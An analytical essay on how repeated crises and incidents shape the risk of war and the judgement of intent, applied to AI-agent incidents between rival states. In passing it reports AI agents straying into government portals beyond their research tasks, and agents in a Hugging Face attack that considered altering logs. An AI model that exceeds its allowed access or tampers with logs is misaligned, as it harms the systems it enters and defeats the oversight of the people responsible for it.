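The multiplier for past crises is a hazard ratio. It measures how many times higher the risk of war is at any moment for pairs of states with earlier crises than for pairs with none. The ratio was 4.3 after one crisis, 17.2 after two, and 20.0 after three or more.

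This counts against the coping view, at least in its simple form. If governments got better at managing crises with practice, the ratio should fall as crises accumulate, and it never does. The results also contradict Leng's three-crisis rule. The second crisis multiplies the risk by four (17.2 ÷ 4.3), whereas a third or later one adds only about 16 per cent (20.0 ÷ 17.2), so the third crisis is not a turning point. Pairs of states that have had many crises could still be coping to some extent, since the pairs least able to manage a crisis may already have gone to war after their first or second.

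Colaresi and Thompson also found that 100 of the 143 rivalries in their data had no crisis, so a rivalry can last for years without one. In *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, Diehl and Goertz count rivalries differently, identifying 1,166 since 1816 but classing only 63 as enduring. Researchers who identify rivals by their repeated confrontations will find that rivals confront each other repeatedly, whatever the cause. Defining rivalry by how governments see each other avoids this circularity.

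Most dyads have never had a crisis and probably never will, so they make an easy comparison group. For a fairer comparison, Colaresi and Thompson ran a second test only on dyads with at least one crisis. But this sample contains only 16 wars, and the standard errors (the usual measure of how uncertain an estimate is) are large. There are about five wars for each group of dyads (those with one, two, and three or more crises), so counting a single war differently could change a group's rate by a fifth. The test therefore can't give a precise estimate of how much a second or third crisis adds to the risk of war.

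### How rare war is even after a crisis

Even a hazard ratio as high as 20 doesn't show how likely war is in absolute terms. The absolute rates below are simple calculations from the counts in Colaresi and Thompson's tables and don't adjust for other differences between dyads.

| | Dyad-years | Wars | Wars per 1,000 dyad-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an earlier crisis | 3,005 | 16 | 5.3 |
| No earlier crisis | about 445,000 | 11 | 0.025 |

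After an earlier crisis, dyads had about one war for every 188 dyad-years. At that rate, a dyad would have roughly a 5 per cent chance of war over ten years. That risk is serious, but war would still be far from likely, even though the figure includes dyads that had been through several crises.

The raw ratio between the two rates is about 215, but it is imprecise because it depends on only 27 wars. Even if the wars were independent of each other, these counts would be consistent with a ratio anywhere from about 100 to 460. The adjusted hazard ratios are much lower, at 4 to 20, so much of the raw gap reflects which states have crises in the first place. Pairs of states that have crises tend to differ from other pairs in ways that also make war more likely, and the controls capture some of those differences. The comparison between the raw and adjusted ratios is rough because the raw ratio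 combines pairs with different numbers of crises.

The adjusted ratios may still be too high. No control variable fully measures how bitter a quarrel is, so some of the effect of that bitterness will show up as an effect of past crises. Controls can also make the ratios too low. If a crisis leads two states to change their armed forces or alliances, and those changes later contribute to a war, a model that holds them constant will leave out part of the crisis's effect. The first problem seems more serious here, because the few dyads with crises are so different from the hundreds of thousands of peaceful dyad-years.

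The counts help identify dangerous pairs of states, whatever the cause. Dyad-years after an earlier crisis made up less than 1 per cent of the total but contained 16 of the 27 wars. The other 11 wars broke out between states with no earlier crisis, so the absence of one does not prove that two states are safe from war.

### Separating the quarrel from the effect of a crisis

Box-Steffensmeier and Zorn think repeated disputes probably indicate deeper and longer-lasting differences than a single dispute does. They also expect states in a continuing series of disputes to respond differently to domestic and international pressure than they would in an isolated one. Both explanations can be true at once, so it is hard to separate them by simply counting disputes.

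Box-Steffensmeier, De Boef and Joyce developed the conditional frailty model for this problem. "Frailty" here means a dyad's hidden tendency to have more crises than other dyads with the same measured characteristics. The model accounts for this tendency and also lets the risk of another crisis change after the first, the second and so on. In the made-up example of 100 dyads, it should attribute the pattern to the ten dyads with a quarrel, provided there were enough years of data. Separating a hidden quarrel from the effect of an earlier crisis is much harder when there are few crises per dyad.

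Some newer research uses militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. These are more common than crises, so they provide more data. *The Multivariate Community Hawkes Model for Dependent Relational Events in Continuous-time Networks* (2022) applies to these disputes a type of model that seismologists use for earthquakes and aftershocks, in which each event raises the rate of further events by an amount that fades over time. The strongest effects were between the same two states. After starting a dispute, a state was more likely to start another against the same target (strength up to about 0.9), and the target was more likely to start one in return (up to about 0.7). Effects that passed through other states were weaker, and some were close to zero.

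This suggests that conflict between two states does make further conflict between them more likely. But the researchers call their analysis exploratory and warn against drawing conclusions about how states behave. One pattern in the results came mainly from Yugoslavia threatening several NATO members in quick succession during a single conflict. The Hugging Face attack raises the same counting problem, because parts of one event will seem to cause each other if researchers record them separately.

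*Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025) combines the two explanations in one model of 2,887 dispute events among 113 states from 1946 to 2012. The model allows for states repeatedly starting disputes with the same targets and responding to disputes by starting new ones. It also sorts pairs of states into hidden classes that may behave differently. This design suits the question, but the data include only states with at least four disputes, so the results describe countries already prone to conflict.

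### Hostility before a crisis

Counting earlier crises misses much of what happens between them. Levin-Banchik (2021), in *Precrisis military hostility and escalation in international crises*, found that crises from 1918 to 2010 were significantly more likely to escalate if the period just before them had been hostile. The result held after controlling for the two states' history and past crises.

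Levin-Banchik proposes two reasons why hostility before a crisis might lead to escalation. The first is that hostility disrupts people's lives, and a tired population demands a harsher response. Leaders who show restraint during the crisis risk more anger if the hostility then resumes. The second is that if two states were already acting aggressively before the crisis, a government that suddenly holds back may appear to lack resolve, so it has to stay aggressive to seem credible. The study supports the link between earlier hostility and escalation but does not show which reason explains it.

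How a crisis starts is a good clue to how violent it will become. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) reports that about a quarter of crises since 1945 involved no violence, a third had minor clashes, another quarter had serious clashes, and 17 per cent became full-scale wars. When the trigger was violent, 61 per cent of crises reached serious clashes or war, compared with 19 per cent when it was a non-violent military move, such as a mobilisation, and 23 per cent when it was verbal, political or economic.

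Crises also escalated more often when leaders thought their state's existence was under threat. Of these crises, 69 per cent reached serious clashes or war, compared with 37 per cent of those with lower stakes. These figures do not show that the opening move or the stakes caused the escalation. A government that has already decided to fight, for example, is likely to open with violence.

Rao also warns against using the chance that any two countries will fight in a given year as a baseline, because that chance is so close to zero that almost any warning will look hysterical. Colaresi and Thompson's 445,000 dyad-years without an earlier crisis are that kind of baseline. Rao's figures cover situations that leaders already see as crises, so they are far higher than the 0.5 per cent a year in the table above. They also include serious clashes that fell short of war.

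Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) analyse 300 crises from 1963 to 2019 as sequences of moves in which a challenger triggers the crisis, the defender responds, and the challenger responds in turn. They argue that whether each side uses violence depends on whether the other has just used it, and that this dependence varies with the opponent's military strength, allies and stability at home. On this account, how a state responds to an AI incident also helps determine how dangerous the incident becomes.

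Even detailed models are poor at predicting which tense situations will turn into crises. *Tipping Points* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the better models, which flagged 125 cases as high-risk, although only 44 of them led to a dispute. Another model was right about 132 of the 134 cases it rated as low-risk for war, but 17 of its 30 high-risk cases never became wars. Such models are better at identifying where war is unlikely than where it will happen.

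Chen and colleagues explain this by separating conditions that make a crisis possible from events that set one off. Military balances and old tensions can explain why relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and Cuba were bad in 1962, but not why Khrushchev decided to send missiles that year. To anticipate the crisis, an analyst would also have needed to know what political pressures the leaders faced and how the Bay of Pigs invasion and the 1961 Berlin crisis had affected their reputations. Past crises can therefore influence particular decisions in ways that a simple count of them misses.

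In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Gartzke goes further. He thinks researchers may learn to anticipate crises but will do little better than chance at predicting which ones become wars. If both governments could foresee a costly war, they would have strong reason to make a deal instead, so wars should come mostly from things neither side could foresee. Rao's figures suggest this is too pessimistic about escalation in general, since the risk varies from about 20 per cent to 61 per cent depending on the type of opening move. But those figures include serious clashes as well as wars, and Gartzke's claim is only about wars.

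### From crises to AI incidents

All of these statistics count crises or military disputes, and most AI incidents never become either. If OpenAI's agents had strayed into ten Australian portals without anyone expecting a fight, Colaresi and Thompson's method would still class Australia and the United States as a pair of states with no earlier crisis. Their hazard ratios therefore don't directly measure the effect of a second or third AI incident. The United States and China, by contrast, have already had several crises, including the one over Taiwan in 1995 and 1996. In these data, the risk was almost as high after two crises as after three or more, so one further crisis over AI might not raise it much.

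The missing figure is the share of incidents between rivals that become crises. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 2 per cent, and that 20 per cent of those crises lead to serious clashes or war, a rate close to Rao's figures for non-violent triggers. One incident would then carry a 0.4 per cent risk of serious fighting, and ten incidents would carry about 4 per cent if no incident affected the next. If each incident instead raised the next one's chance of becoming a crisis by one percentage point, the risk over ten incidents would be about 12 per cent. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

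Rao's categories are also hard to apply to AI. An agent that copies files has not used violence in the ordinary sense, but a government might see an AI attack on a power grid as closer to a missile strike than to a diplomatic protest. Perceived stakes may be a better guide. A stray agent might seem to threaten a country's survival if it got into a nuclear warning system, but not if it got into a health statistics portal.

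Leng's mechanism is harder to apply because it depends on one side winning and the other losing, so that the loser has a failure to make up for. Many AI incidents involve no bargaining, so neither side wins or loses. The mechanism could apply if the affected government demands that the other state shut down a system or pay compensation, and the other state publicly refuses. If the government then drops its demand, it has lost the dispute, and on Leng's account it would take a harder line the next time.

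Levin-Banchik's findings are a closer parallel, because they concern what happens before a crisis. Repeated AI failures could wear down a population's patience much as border skirmishes do, particularly if they interrupt electricity or health care. But the study measured military hostility, and a malfunction counts as hostile only if the affected government believes someone caused it deliberately. A series of incidents that officials accept as accidents may only irritate them.

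Trouble may also be easier to stop at this early stage. Lobell, James and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Understanding Near Crises and Escalation in World Politics* that prevention does far more good during a near crisis than after a full crisis has begun. Testing whether this holds for AI would require records of incidents that rival governments settled quietly and may have kept secret.

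## How governments decide whether an incident was deliberate

To judge whether an incident was an accident or an attack, a government has to answer five questions: what happened, which system did it, who ran that system, whether the operator ordered the act, and whether the operator could have prevented it. Officials rarely settle one question before starting on the next, but a mistake on an early question can make the later answers wrong too. For example, if a government identifies the wrong operator, studying that operator's motives won't show whether the incident was deliberate.

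### What happened, and which system did it

Even after a missile strike, which leaves wreckage, a government trying to learn another country's position may find conflicting accounts. In 2026, during the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile killed around 175 people, mostly children, at a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. According to Common Dreams, a left-leaning American news site, US military investigators reportedly determined that the missile was American and a Republican senator apologised on television, but President Trump blamed Tehran.

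The evidence left by a network intrusion is mostly logs, which an AI agent may be able to alter. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face considered doing this. The developer has a fuller record, including the agent's instructions and each step it took, but that record is on a private company's servers, possibly in the rival country.

Working out which part of a system failed can also take a long time. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The US Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software, according to *Machine Failing* (2024). A foreign government would not have had the navy's access to the ship, crew and software.

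Sometimes the human and mechanical causes of an incident can't be separated. An American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, a Royal Air Force inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, the battery's autonomous operation and the Tornado's failure to broadcast its identity. A government could use these findings to support blaming either the machine or the people.

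Investigators can often recreate a fault in ordinary equipment. This is harder with AI agents because they don't behave the same way each time. The UK AI Security Institute's tests found an 8 per cent risk of straying. If every run carried that risk, an investigator who repeated the task ten times would have about a 43 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Failing to reproduce the behaviour would therefore be weak evidence that someone had directed the original act.

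### Who ran the system

The nationality of an AI model's developer is weak evidence of who used the model, because anyone can download and run an open one. A cruise missile is stronger evidence, because usually only a few armed forces own a given type. The group accused of taking documents from Tajikistan's government used freely available software, and Hugging Face, an American company, used a Chinese model to investigate American AI agents.

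If the attackers used a company's service, the company can inspect their accounts, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. The accounts show what the attackers did, but not necessarily who they work for. The accused government will also point out that the company is based in a rival country and may sell to that country's armed forces.

Identifying a private operator does not settle what role the state played. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, explains that the international rule against intervention assumes a state acted on purpose, but an algorithm can reshape another country's public debate with no motive and no government directing it. To decide whether a state is responsible for a private group's actions, international lawyers generally ask whether the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A company that lost control of an AI agent during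 a test would not meet that standard, so its government would probably not be responsible for the intrusion itself.

A defence ministry has less reason to give the other government the benefit of the doubt. An official who sees AI developers as military contractors, as the Russian deputy minister Alimov does, may treat proof that a company ran the agent as confirmation that the incident was deliberate.

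### Whether anyone ordered it

Soldiers also do things their governments never ordered. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) recounts how Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without authorisation from Moscow during the 1962 missile crisis. American leaders could not be sure at the time that Moscow had not authorised the attack, but Moscow could find out who had given the order to fire.

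With an AI agent, there may be no such order, because operators give the agent a goal and it chooses the steps. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal was researching medical spending, so its instructions could be published in full without revealing any plan to break in. A missing order is therefore also weaker evidence that an incident was accidental. A government that wanted to be able to deny an attack could set a broad goal, remove the safeguards and let its agents work out how to reach it.

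Investigators would learn more from the operator's other choices, such as whether someone gave a research agent hacking tools it did not need or let it keep running after the first alarm. Neither would prove intent, since careless developers do both, but either would be harder to explain away than the absence of an order.

### Whether the operator could have prevented it

Carelessness covers a wide range between an accident nobody could foresee and a deliberate attack. The public seems to recognise these degrees. According to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, the researcher Roblin compared reactions to civilian deaths described as accidental, foreseeable or intentional, and found that support for the use of force was lower when the deaths were foreseeable than when they were accidental, and lowest when they were intentional. People's reactions followed moral reasoning more than legal reasoning.

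People also tend to see intent in harm that someone merely tolerated. In a 2003 study, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a New York park about a company chairman who starts a programme for profit, knowing how it will affect the environment and not caring. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent said he had done so intentionally, compared with only 23 per cent when it helped. Officials may likewise infer intent if they learn that a developer ran its agents despite knowing that they sometimes broke into other systems. This makes a second incident harder to excuse, because the developer already knew of the risk from the first.

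States can admit a preventable mistake while denying intent. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 staff and patients. The US military disciplined 16 service members but called the strike a "tragic accident" and concluded that no one had committed a war crime, as *“Mistakes” in War* (2024) recounts. A government gives something up when it punishes its own personnel, and doing so shows that it did not approve of what happened. It is harder to know whom to punish for an AI agent's unexpected behaviour. The engineer may have followed every rule, and the commander who approved the system may not have known it could fail in that way.

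### The accident excuse

A government can easily blame an attack on an AI malfunction, and the claim is hard to disprove. The claim alone is weak evidence, because a government that had ordered the attack would make it as readily as one whose system had really malfunctioned. It would be more credible if the government also did something a guilty one would avoid, such as handing over complete logs or letting foreign investigators run the model themselves.

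Even an innocent government may refuse to share a military system's logs or give access to its model. The logs could show a rival how to deceive the system, and access to the model could reveal what the system does in wartime. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of guilt. Logs handed over weeks later are also weak evidence of innocence, because officials have had time to edit them. Logs copied automatically to a neutral body during the operation would be more convincing, if governments could agree on such a body.

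Civilian developers have fewer secrets of this kind. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face attack, and Chinese commentators largely accepted that the company had been careless. But METR and Redwood are both American, and Beijing might want its own investigators if agents entered a Chinese ministry.

A government's public response to an incident does not reliably show what it believes. A victim's government may doubt the excuse but still accept it in public to avoid a fight. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into Turkish airspace in October 2015, Russia went further and denied having lost any aircraft (Lin-Greenberg, 2019, *Remote Controlled Restraint*).

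### Belgrade, Hainan and the BrahMos missile

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said the CIA had meant to target a nearby Yugoslav arms agency but had picked the wrong building, partly because its databases were out of date. According to the commentary site Perrspectives, President Clinton apologised to China's people and leaders and sent a senior diplomat, Thomas Pickering, to present the American account. Clinton also said in the apology that the military campaign, which China opposed, would continue until Yugoslavia met NATO's conditions, and this probably made the apology less effective. Chinese officials rejected the American explanation, crowds attacked the US embassy in Beijing, and many people in China continued to believe that the bombing was deliberate.

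On 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days while each government blamed the other's pilot. The United States then sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without clearance. China could present this as an apology, while the United States insisted that it had not accepted blame.

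On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew about 124 km into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu. Pakistan's military described it as unarmed, and nobody died. Pakistan announced the crash the next day, and India acknowledged the launch a day later, expressing regret and blaming a technical malfunction during maintenance. India's inquiry later blamed human error instead, and in August India dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures.

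| | Belgrade, 1999 | EP-3, 2001 | BrahMos, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Three | One | None |
| Admission | Within about a day | Each side blamed the other | After two days |
| Explanation | Wrong building | The other pilot's flying | Malfunction, later human error |
| Joint inquiry | None | None | Pakistan asked, India declined |
| Response | Violent protests, suspended military contacts | Crew held for 11 days | Protests, no retaliation |

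The United States admitted its mistake faster than India did but met with far more anger, so a quick admission does not explain the difference. None of the three cases had a joint inquiry, so that does not explain it either. Poor relations can't be the whole explanation, because India and Pakistan had fought several wars and had carried out air strikes against each other in 2019, although they had renewed a ceasefire along their disputed border in 2021.

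The difference in damage fits the two governments' reactions better. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade killed three people, while the Indian missile that landed near Mian Channu killed no one, so Pakistan's leaders had less public anger to satisfy. The target probably mattered too. The bombs in Belgrade hit the building they were aimed at, and outsiders had not seen the earlier office work where the mistake was made. This made it hard to believe that a powerful air force had hit an embassy by accident. Landing a single unarmed missile near a provincial town would be a strange way to attack, and Pakistan's air force had tracked the missile's flight itself.

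Three cases are too few to separate these explanations, because the incident with the most deaths also had the most suspicious target. Still, the comparison suggests that an AI incident would be hardest to explain if it resembled the Belgrade case, for example if a targeting system accurately hit the wrong building because of old data. The system's owner could truthfully say that nothing had malfunctioned. An agent that strays into a statistics portal is closer to the BrahMos case.

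A shared inquiry might give both governments a reason to wait, as one did in 1904. That October, Russian warships fired on British fishing boats at Dogger Bank in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Britain prepared for war, but the two governments agreed to refer the matter to an international commission. The commission found that there had been no torpedo boats but avoided discrediting the Russian admiral, and Russia paid compensation. A similar inquiry into an AI incident would need access to the model and its logs as well as to witnesses.

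Apologies may also help. *Apology Diplomacy*, a study of their effect on a state's international image, concludes that they may be a powerful tool of public diplomacy. But one of its main examples is Germany's 1951 apology for the Holocaust, in which a new government acknowledged crimes that were plainly deliberate. Clinton's task after the Belgrade bombing was harder, because he wanted Chinese people to believe his account of what had happened as well as accept his regret.

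### What experiments have found

Experiments can vary one feature of an incident at a time, which history does not allow. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, recruited 1,761 Americans online and had them read about a dispute between the United States and China over the East China Sea. Some read nothing more. Others also read, by random assignment, about one of four incidents:

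- China deliberately shot down a US plane, killing the pilot.
- US and Chinese planes flew dangerously close and collided, killing the US pilot.
- The planes flew just as close but did not collide.
- A US pilot on a routine patrol died when his plane crashed in a storm.

The deliberate attack raised the share willing to use military force from 40 to 64 per cent. The death in the storm did not change any of the four measures of resolve. The most relevant result is that readers preferred more escalation when the planes collided than when they narrowly missed, even though both groups had similar beliefs about China's military intent. Readers also accepted higher economic costs after the collision, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

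So people can become more willing to fight over a death they do not think the rival intended. Dafoe and colleagues explain this mainly by reputation and honour. After both the attack and the collision, respondents gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot. A preliminary study in China gave similar results, so the effect may not be limited to Americans. If AI incidents work the same way, proof of an accident won't always calm the public. A fatal malfunction could harden opinion during a standoff even if it would not at a calmer time.

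Lin-Greenberg tested whether people react less strongly to losing a drone than a crewed aircraft. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to respond after a fictional state, Katunia, shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams lost an unarmed Predator drone, and three lost a plane with four people aboard. All three teams that lost the crewed plane proposed military strikes, and none of the drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference to which three teams proposed strikes, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that they were the three that lost the crewed plane.

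The discussions help explain the result. Members of the drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the downing of a crewed plane, even when the pilot survived.

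Russia behaved similarly in 2015. It ignored the loss of a drone, but when Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, it responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels, sanctions on Turkey and a halt to Russian tourism there. A Russian pilot had died, though, and this was the second shootdown in two months, so the drone's lack of a crew may not fully explain Russia's earlier restraint.

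In all these cases, the rival attacked a machine on purpose. In an AI incident, the machine is more likely to do the harm, and there the evidence points the other way. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, asked American national security experts about accidents in which a rival's weapon killed US troops. The experts thought an accident with an AI-enabled weapon deserved retaliation more than one involving only human operators. This is direct experimental evidence about an AI accident between rivals, and it suggests that blaming the system could make retaliation more likely.

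Its scope is narrow because the experts were all American and were judging a hypothetical incident described to them as an accident. A real government would first have to decide whether to believe that it was an accident. A second finding might work in the opposite direction. The experts were less likely to favour military action if AI had analysed the intelligence than if humans had, so a government that used AI to trace an incident might be slower to strike back.

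*Algorithmic Aversion* cites psychological evidence that people forgive human errors more readily than machine errors. This may be because they expect machines to be reliable. The researchers asked 999 Americans to choose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for a UN-backed operation against insurgents. Support shifted quickly to the autonomous drone when it was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target. Telling people that a military commander would take responsibility for civilian deaths had no clear effect.

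*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, from Peace Research Center Prague, describes a later experiment in which people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China reacted similarly to information about risk. The Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall. Both studies measured whether people would accept the use of such weapons, so they give only indirect evidence about how people would judge a rival's accident. They suggest that a good safety record would reassure people more than a promise that somebody is accountable.

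None of these experiments tests whether officials would believe a rival that blamed an AI malfunction, or how much an apology or shared logs would change their minds. Samotin (2026) used a survey experiment to study a different question, whether militaries rely too heavily on advice from AI. A useful test would describe the same unexplained intrusion to all the officials and vary what the other government did next.

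### The case that wars are not accidents

Lin-Greenberg thinks analysts worry too much about accidental war. In *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), posted by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he argues that few wars in history have started without policymakers authorising them. An incident does not start a war by itself, because leaders decide how to respond and often try to de-escalate. The United States did not retaliate when Soviet forces shot down its plane over Cuba in 1962. It did not go to war with Iran in January 2024 after an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers, and Iran's large missile and drone attack on Israel that April did not lead to full-scale war either.

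The argument is persuasive and fits the low rates of war after earlier crises, but it covers only whether a single incident leads directly to war. The restraint of 2024 did not settle the dispute with Iran, and by 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with it. Leaders chose that war, which is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's claim, and nothing here shows that the incidents of 2024 caused it.

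A restrained response can also commit a government to a harsher one next time. When Kennedy held back over Cuba, he told his advisers that if the Soviets fired on more planes, the United States should destroy the missile sites from the air. The drone teams in Lin-Greenberg's wargames also avoided strikes but took other military steps. One planned to send fighter escorts with future drones and threatened force if Katunia attacked again, another raised the alert level of US forces, and a third staged a show of force near the border. All of these steps would put more armed forces close to a rival, where another malfunction could do more harm.

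Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks on drones could bring stronger responses, especially from states that have few drones. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he also expects drones to make confrontations more frequent but usually less intense, because leaders take more risks when no crew is in danger. If AI agents have the same effect, governments will have more incidents to interpret, even if each one is less likely to lead to fighting.

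Pakistan never retaliated in the BrahMos case, but when India dismissed the three officers and treated the matter as closed, Pakistan's foreign ministry rejected India's findings and repeated its demand for a joint inquiry.

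## How a run of incidents changes what states believe about a rival

When an Indian BrahMos missile crashed near Mian Channu in 2022, Pakistan had only one malfunction to judge. If a second Indian missile had come down that May and a third in July, Pakistani officials would probably have found each explanation harder to believe than the last, even if India had supported them all equally well. Some of that extra suspicion would have been justified, and how much can be calculated with simple arithmetic. The rest would have come from how officials perceive a rival and from domestic politics.

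### What the number of incidents can show

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It combines the earlier belief with the likelihood ratio, which here means how much more probable an incident is if the rival is hostile than if it is not. With beliefs written as odds, the rule is a multiplication:

new odds of hostility = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is hostile, meaning that the rival would disguise attacks as accidents. The odds are 1 to 4. If an incident is twice as likely from a hostile rival as from one that is not hostile, one incident raises the odds to 2 to 4, or 33 per cent, and four incidents raise them to 16 to 4, or 80 per cent.

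| Incidents so far | Belief in hostility, separate causes | Belief in hostility, one known fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 34% |
| 3 | 67% | 36% |
| 4 | 80% | 37% |

Each incident is weak evidence that a rival is hostile, but four together are strong evidence if they are independent. The right-hand column covers the case where they aren't. Once officials know that a faulty navigation update sends one model of drone off course, they expect more drones to stray whether or not the rival is hostile. Each later incident in that column is therefore assumed to be only 1.05 times as probable from a hostile rival as from a non-hostile one, so belief that the rival is hostile hardly rises. A government that doubled the odds of hostility after every incident would be counting one fault as four pieces of evidence.

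The initial belief matters just as much. An ally that first saw a 1 per cent chance of hostility would raise its estimate to only 14 per cent after four separate incidents, while a rival that started at 50 per cent would reach 94 per cent, and both would have reasoned correctly from the same events. All these figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the likelihood ratio for AI incidents.

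### Hostile or merely careless

A rival may also be careless, meaning that it does not want to attack anyone but makes little effort to control its systems. Suppose the government initially believes there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is hostile, a 30 per cent chance that it is careless and a 50 per cent chance that it is careful. In any month, a hostile or careless rival has a 50 per cent chance of causing an incident, and a careful one has a 10 per cent chance. After an incident, the government updates its beliefs by multiplying each one by that type of rival's chance of causing an incident, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent.

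| Incidents in successive months | Hostile | Careless | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| 2 | 38% | 58% | 4% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 1% |

After three incidents the government can be almost sure that the rival is dangerous, but it has learned nothing about whether the danger comes from malice or carelessness. The odds of malice to carelessness are still 2 to 3, as they were at the start. More incidents wouldn't change them, because both kinds of rival cause incidents equally often. The probability the government assigns to hostility has doubled only because it has all but ruled out a careful rival.

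Other evidence can help distinguish hostility from carelessness. Suppose investigators find that all three incidents hit systems of military value, and that this pattern is three times as likely if the rival is hostile as if it is careless. Belief in hostility then rises to about 66 per cent. If the rival instead hands over complete logs at once, and a careless state is five times as likely to do that as a hostile one, belief in hostility falls to about 12 per cent. Leaving a known fault in place for months also suggests carelessness, though a hostile state might do the same to keep the fault as an excuse.

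Months without incidents are also evidence, and governments can easily overlook them. If the three incidents were spread over a year with nine quiet months, the same calculation would give a 61 per cent probability that the rival is careful and 15 per cent that it is hostile. Several stray-agent cases of 2026 became public at almost the same time, so an official who dated them by their disclosure would leave out the quiet weeks between them and end up too suspicious.

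### How existing beliefs shape the reading of new events

The arithmetic assumes that officials weigh an incident as evidence without being swayed by what they already think. But in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that decision-makers tend to fit new information into their existing image of another state, especially when the information is ambiguous. He cited a psychology experiment in which researchers briefly showed people playing cards, some of them in the wrong colour, such as red spades. People took longer to recognise these cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Once they had correctly identified one, however, they spotted others much faster.

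A ministry that has never dealt with a stray AI agent may mistake the first one for espionage, because that is the explanation it knows. If investigators establish what happened, officials should recognise the next stray agent sooner, so the first case in a series matters more than its damage would suggest.

Officials can also count a suspicion twice by treating an ambiguous incident as new evidence for it. For example, one official might put the probability that a rival is hostile at 67 per cent and another at 33 per cent. An intrusion that is equally likely whether or not the rival is hostile should change neither estimate. If each official instead counts it as two-to-one evidence for what they already expected, their estimates move to 80 and 20 per cent. They then disagree more than before, though each feels better informed. Jervis had this in mind when he warned that many events give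 less independent support to a belief than decision-makers first realise.

He did not regard this as merely irrational. Evidence about intentions is nearly always ambiguous, rivals do try to deceive each other, and a government that dropped its view of a rival after every surprising report would be just as badly off as one that never changed it. In his account, Winston Churchill was right about Hitler and Neville Chamberlain was wrong, but Churchill fitted each German action to his expectations much as Chamberlain did. A suspicious reading of an AI incident can therefore be biased and still be true.

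A state's past behaviour can sustain a rival's image of it after that image has stopped being accurate. For at least ten years after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, most European statesmen thought that Bismarck, the German chancellor, had aggressive plans, although his main aim was to keep what Germany had won. His manoeuvres to preserve peace looked much like the ones he had used to prepare for war. Similarly, a state that had once passed off a cyberattack as a malfunction would have difficulty convincing a rival that a later malfunction was real.

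Jervis expected people to keep their existing beliefs more easily when contradictory evidence arrives bit by bit, because they can dismiss each piece or treat it as an exception. A developer that releases reassuring logs one file at a time may therefore change few minds in a hostile ministry, while a full report might force officials to reconsider. The same habit can protect a trusted state, whose partners may excuse one incident after another until somebody lists them together.

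### Seeing a plan behind separate mistakes

Jervis also thought that governments see other states as more centralised and disciplined than they really are. Officials know about the confusion and bargaining in their own ministries, but they see only the final result of another government's decisions, so they look for a plan behind it. In the late 1880s the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their representatives on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that its own representatives were following orders and that the other side's conduct was official policy, so both grew more suspicious.

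AI agents could easily cause a similar misunderstanding. An official who, like Alimov, sees AI developers as contractors for their government would interpret three intrusions by agents from three American companies as steps in one campaign. But the companies might have trained their agents in similar ways and given them the same weakness. The incidents would then be closer to one fault than to three independent pieces of evidence, and the official would have drawn the wrong conclusion from a real pattern.

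Jervis expected a state harmed by another's action to believe that the harm was intended. He also expected states that mean no harm to assume that others can see this. Together these beliefs can start a spiral. Suppose a rival's drone strays across the border because of a software error, and the affected government moves air defences closer. The rival knows that the drone strayed by mistake, so it sees the move as an unprovoked build-up and sends more patrols. The affected government takes the patrols as proof that the drone's crossing was deliberate. Neither side wanted a confrontation, but each can now cite the other's military movements as evidence of hostility.

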